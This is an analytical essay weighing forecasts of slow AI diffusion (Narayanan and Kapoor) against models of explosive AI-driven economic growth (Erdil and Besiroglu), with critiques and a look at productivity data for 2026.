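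Adoption figures can overstate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also expect that even if every present-day task were automated, people would move to work that machines can't yet do.

Forecasters have made this mistake. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of what AI would be like in 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded.

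But electricity is an imperfect guide to AI. Unlike an electric motor, AI can help with its own adoption by writing software, reorganizing work and training staff. A new company built around AI has no old processes to replace, and it can take customers from companies that adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also made some risky predictions about AI itself, including that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, argues that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated AI's abilities, but their argument about diffusion doesn't depend on those predictions.

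In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani while announcing a new research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They criticize both AI executives who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

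Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years. They agree with the skeptic about the bottleneck but also want to ask how trials could become faster. This makes their forecast less certain, because a bottleneck that people can remove may not last for decades. AI will change the economy faster if their reforms succeed.

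### Workers that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu make the strongest economic case for a fast change. They think growth stays steady today because a country can use its output to build more machines but not to produce more workers. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. In the past, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. That loop would start again, with more chips taking the place of more people.

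Suppose an economy of this kind doubles its machines and its AI workers. Copying every factory along with its staff should double output. Doubling research effort also improves technology in the long run, by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, if Bloom and colleagues are right about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling the inputs therefore raises output about 2.5-fold. That leaves more to reinvest per machine and worker than before, so growth speeds up.

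Copying may not work quite so well, for instance because land runs short. If doubling the machines and workers alone multiplies output by 2^β, then doubling everything multiplies it by

2^(β + 0.32).

Growth accelerates when this is more than 2, which requires β to be above 0.68. Without AI workers, only machines can multiply, and β is about 0.3, so the total is 0.62 and there is no explosion. The figure of 0.32 was much too low for research alone to cause an explosion, but here better ideas only have to add a little to the returns from more machines and workers.

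A second model leaves out technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 calculations per second and worked out that the chips and electricity to match it would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. An economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could then grow by 30 percent a year just by adding AI workers. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy could not grow that fast at 2023 prices. Kurzweil's estimate was twenty times the one they used. They expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold difference in about eight years. But the $15,000 leaves out the robots that AI workers would need for physical jobs such as laying bricks or washing patients.

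In their third argument, people still do some of the work. If AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free, everyone can move to the remaining 10 percent, and output could rise a hundredfold even with an elasticity as low as 0.5. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold gain over ten years means growth of 58 percent a year. Over forty years, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electricity might suggest, it means 12 percent a year. So even if AI spreads slowly, the economy could grow faster than China's did during its boom.

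Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and people's preference for human service, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, even assuming that AI able to do nearly all human work arrives. Economists have tested the growth models only on economies very different from the one being predicted.

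### What the models assume

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is a useful critique because it predicts an intelligence explosion and a dramatic acceleration of science, yet describes sustained growth of 30 percent as hard to imagine. It compares the reasoning behind models of explosive growth to the old joke about an economist on a desert island who opens a can by assuming a can opener. The models assume that workers can multiply without limit, and explosive growth follows almost automatically from that assumption.

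One complaint is that the return to research will fall from 0.32 toward zero as AI researchers multiply. This would stop growth from accelerating but wouldn't necessarily keep it low, because growth reaches 30 percent in the second model without any research. Another complaint in the critique is that gains in one industry may not add up across the economy. A pizzeria may get better as it gets bigger, but customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, where knowing how to make pizza is of limited use. This is a good objection to specialized machines but a weaker one to AI workers that can learn to make hamburgers.

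It is harder to say who would buy all the output. Businesses still need customers when their machines work for nothing, and even a very rich person has only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. Owners could keep investing in more machines, and governments could buy weapons, so output might rise for a long time without anyone consuming much more. But such growth would do little for most people's lives, and it would depend on owners continuing to build factories whose products few people wanted.

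Land and energy are less of an obstacle at first. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people could expand their use of both about a hundredfold before running out. Output growing at 30 percent a year rises a hundredfold in about 18 years, so these limits would allow explosive growth, but only briefly unless production also became more efficient.

Institutions may limit growth sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent and briefly reached 15, as a sign that 30 percent may be possible. The foundation's critique replies that China started from a much lower base and could copy what richer countries had already done. A country at the frontier would have to approve, build and insure things nobody had tried before, at ten times the usual speed. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold AI back for long, and point out that England failed to keep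 its industrial machinery secret despite banning skilled workers from emigrating. But England's rivals wanted the machines, whereas much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from hospitals, courts and companies that have their own reasons to be careful.

### The figures for 2026

By late 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures and was writing most of the code at leading AI companies, so its economic effects should be easier to find than they were in Nordhaus's data. But total growth is a poor test of what AI can do, because building a data center adds to output whether or not the machines inside turn out to be useful.

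Output per hour is a better test. In the United States it was still growing by about 2 percent a year, above the 1.3 percent that had worried Gordon but below the 2.5 percent of the internet boom. That rate alone is not evidence that anything unusual had happened to technology.

A further rise in capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's two positive signs, would not by itself be evidence of AI's influence, because that share had already been rising for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

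Much faster coding can lead to only modest gains in a software company's overall output. Anthropic's engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, but the company did not think that AI had even doubled the speed of its research. Similarly, if coding is a third of the work behind a new program, making it three times as fast raises the number of releases by less than 30 percent, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

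Another obstacle, according to Kapoor and colleagues, is that AI's performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on tasks with easily checked answers. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work in an ordinary company is also open-ended, so AI's success at proving theorems may be a poor guide to how soon it can take over that work.

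### Why slow growth so far settles little

Proponents can accept all of these figures, because Erdil and Besiroglu's models predict explosive growth only once AI can do most work. Their third argument implies that the early effects should be small. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first 5 percent of tasks raises output by about 11 percent, which would be hard to notice if spread over several years. Automating half of all tasks quadruples output. Going from 90 to 95 percent also quadruples it, because the remaining tasks had been limiting total output.

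Proponents and critics both expected roughly what has happened. Events therefore haven't refuted the proponents yet, but they also can't count rapid progress in the laboratory as evidence that explosive economic growth is coming.

A break in history could also fail to show up in growth figures. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that military strength or chip production might grow explosively even if people's tastes kept measured output from doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and the caution that slows hospitals' adoption of AI may matter less to an army that fears its rival. In 2015 Nordhaus found no sign of machines replacing labor in US defense, where the share of spending that went to pay had risen slightly over two decades. A more recent figure would be useful.

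In the civilian economy, the first sign of a rapid transformation would be gains from AI reaching customers, with software releases and downloads rising nearly as fast as the amount of code. Output per hour would then have to grow faster than it did in the internet boom, for longer than eight years and in industries such as construction and health care as well as software. Labor's share of income would also fall much faster. Nordhaus's date of about 2100 assumes that capital's share rises by roughly 40 percentage points at half a point a year, but at four points a year the same rise would take a decade.

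If AI could do nearly all office work for less than people cost, and a decade later output per hour was still growing by only 2 percent a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right that change would be slow. Erdil and Besiroglu could still argue that robots had not caught up, so the price of a machine that can do ordinary physical work is also worth tracking.
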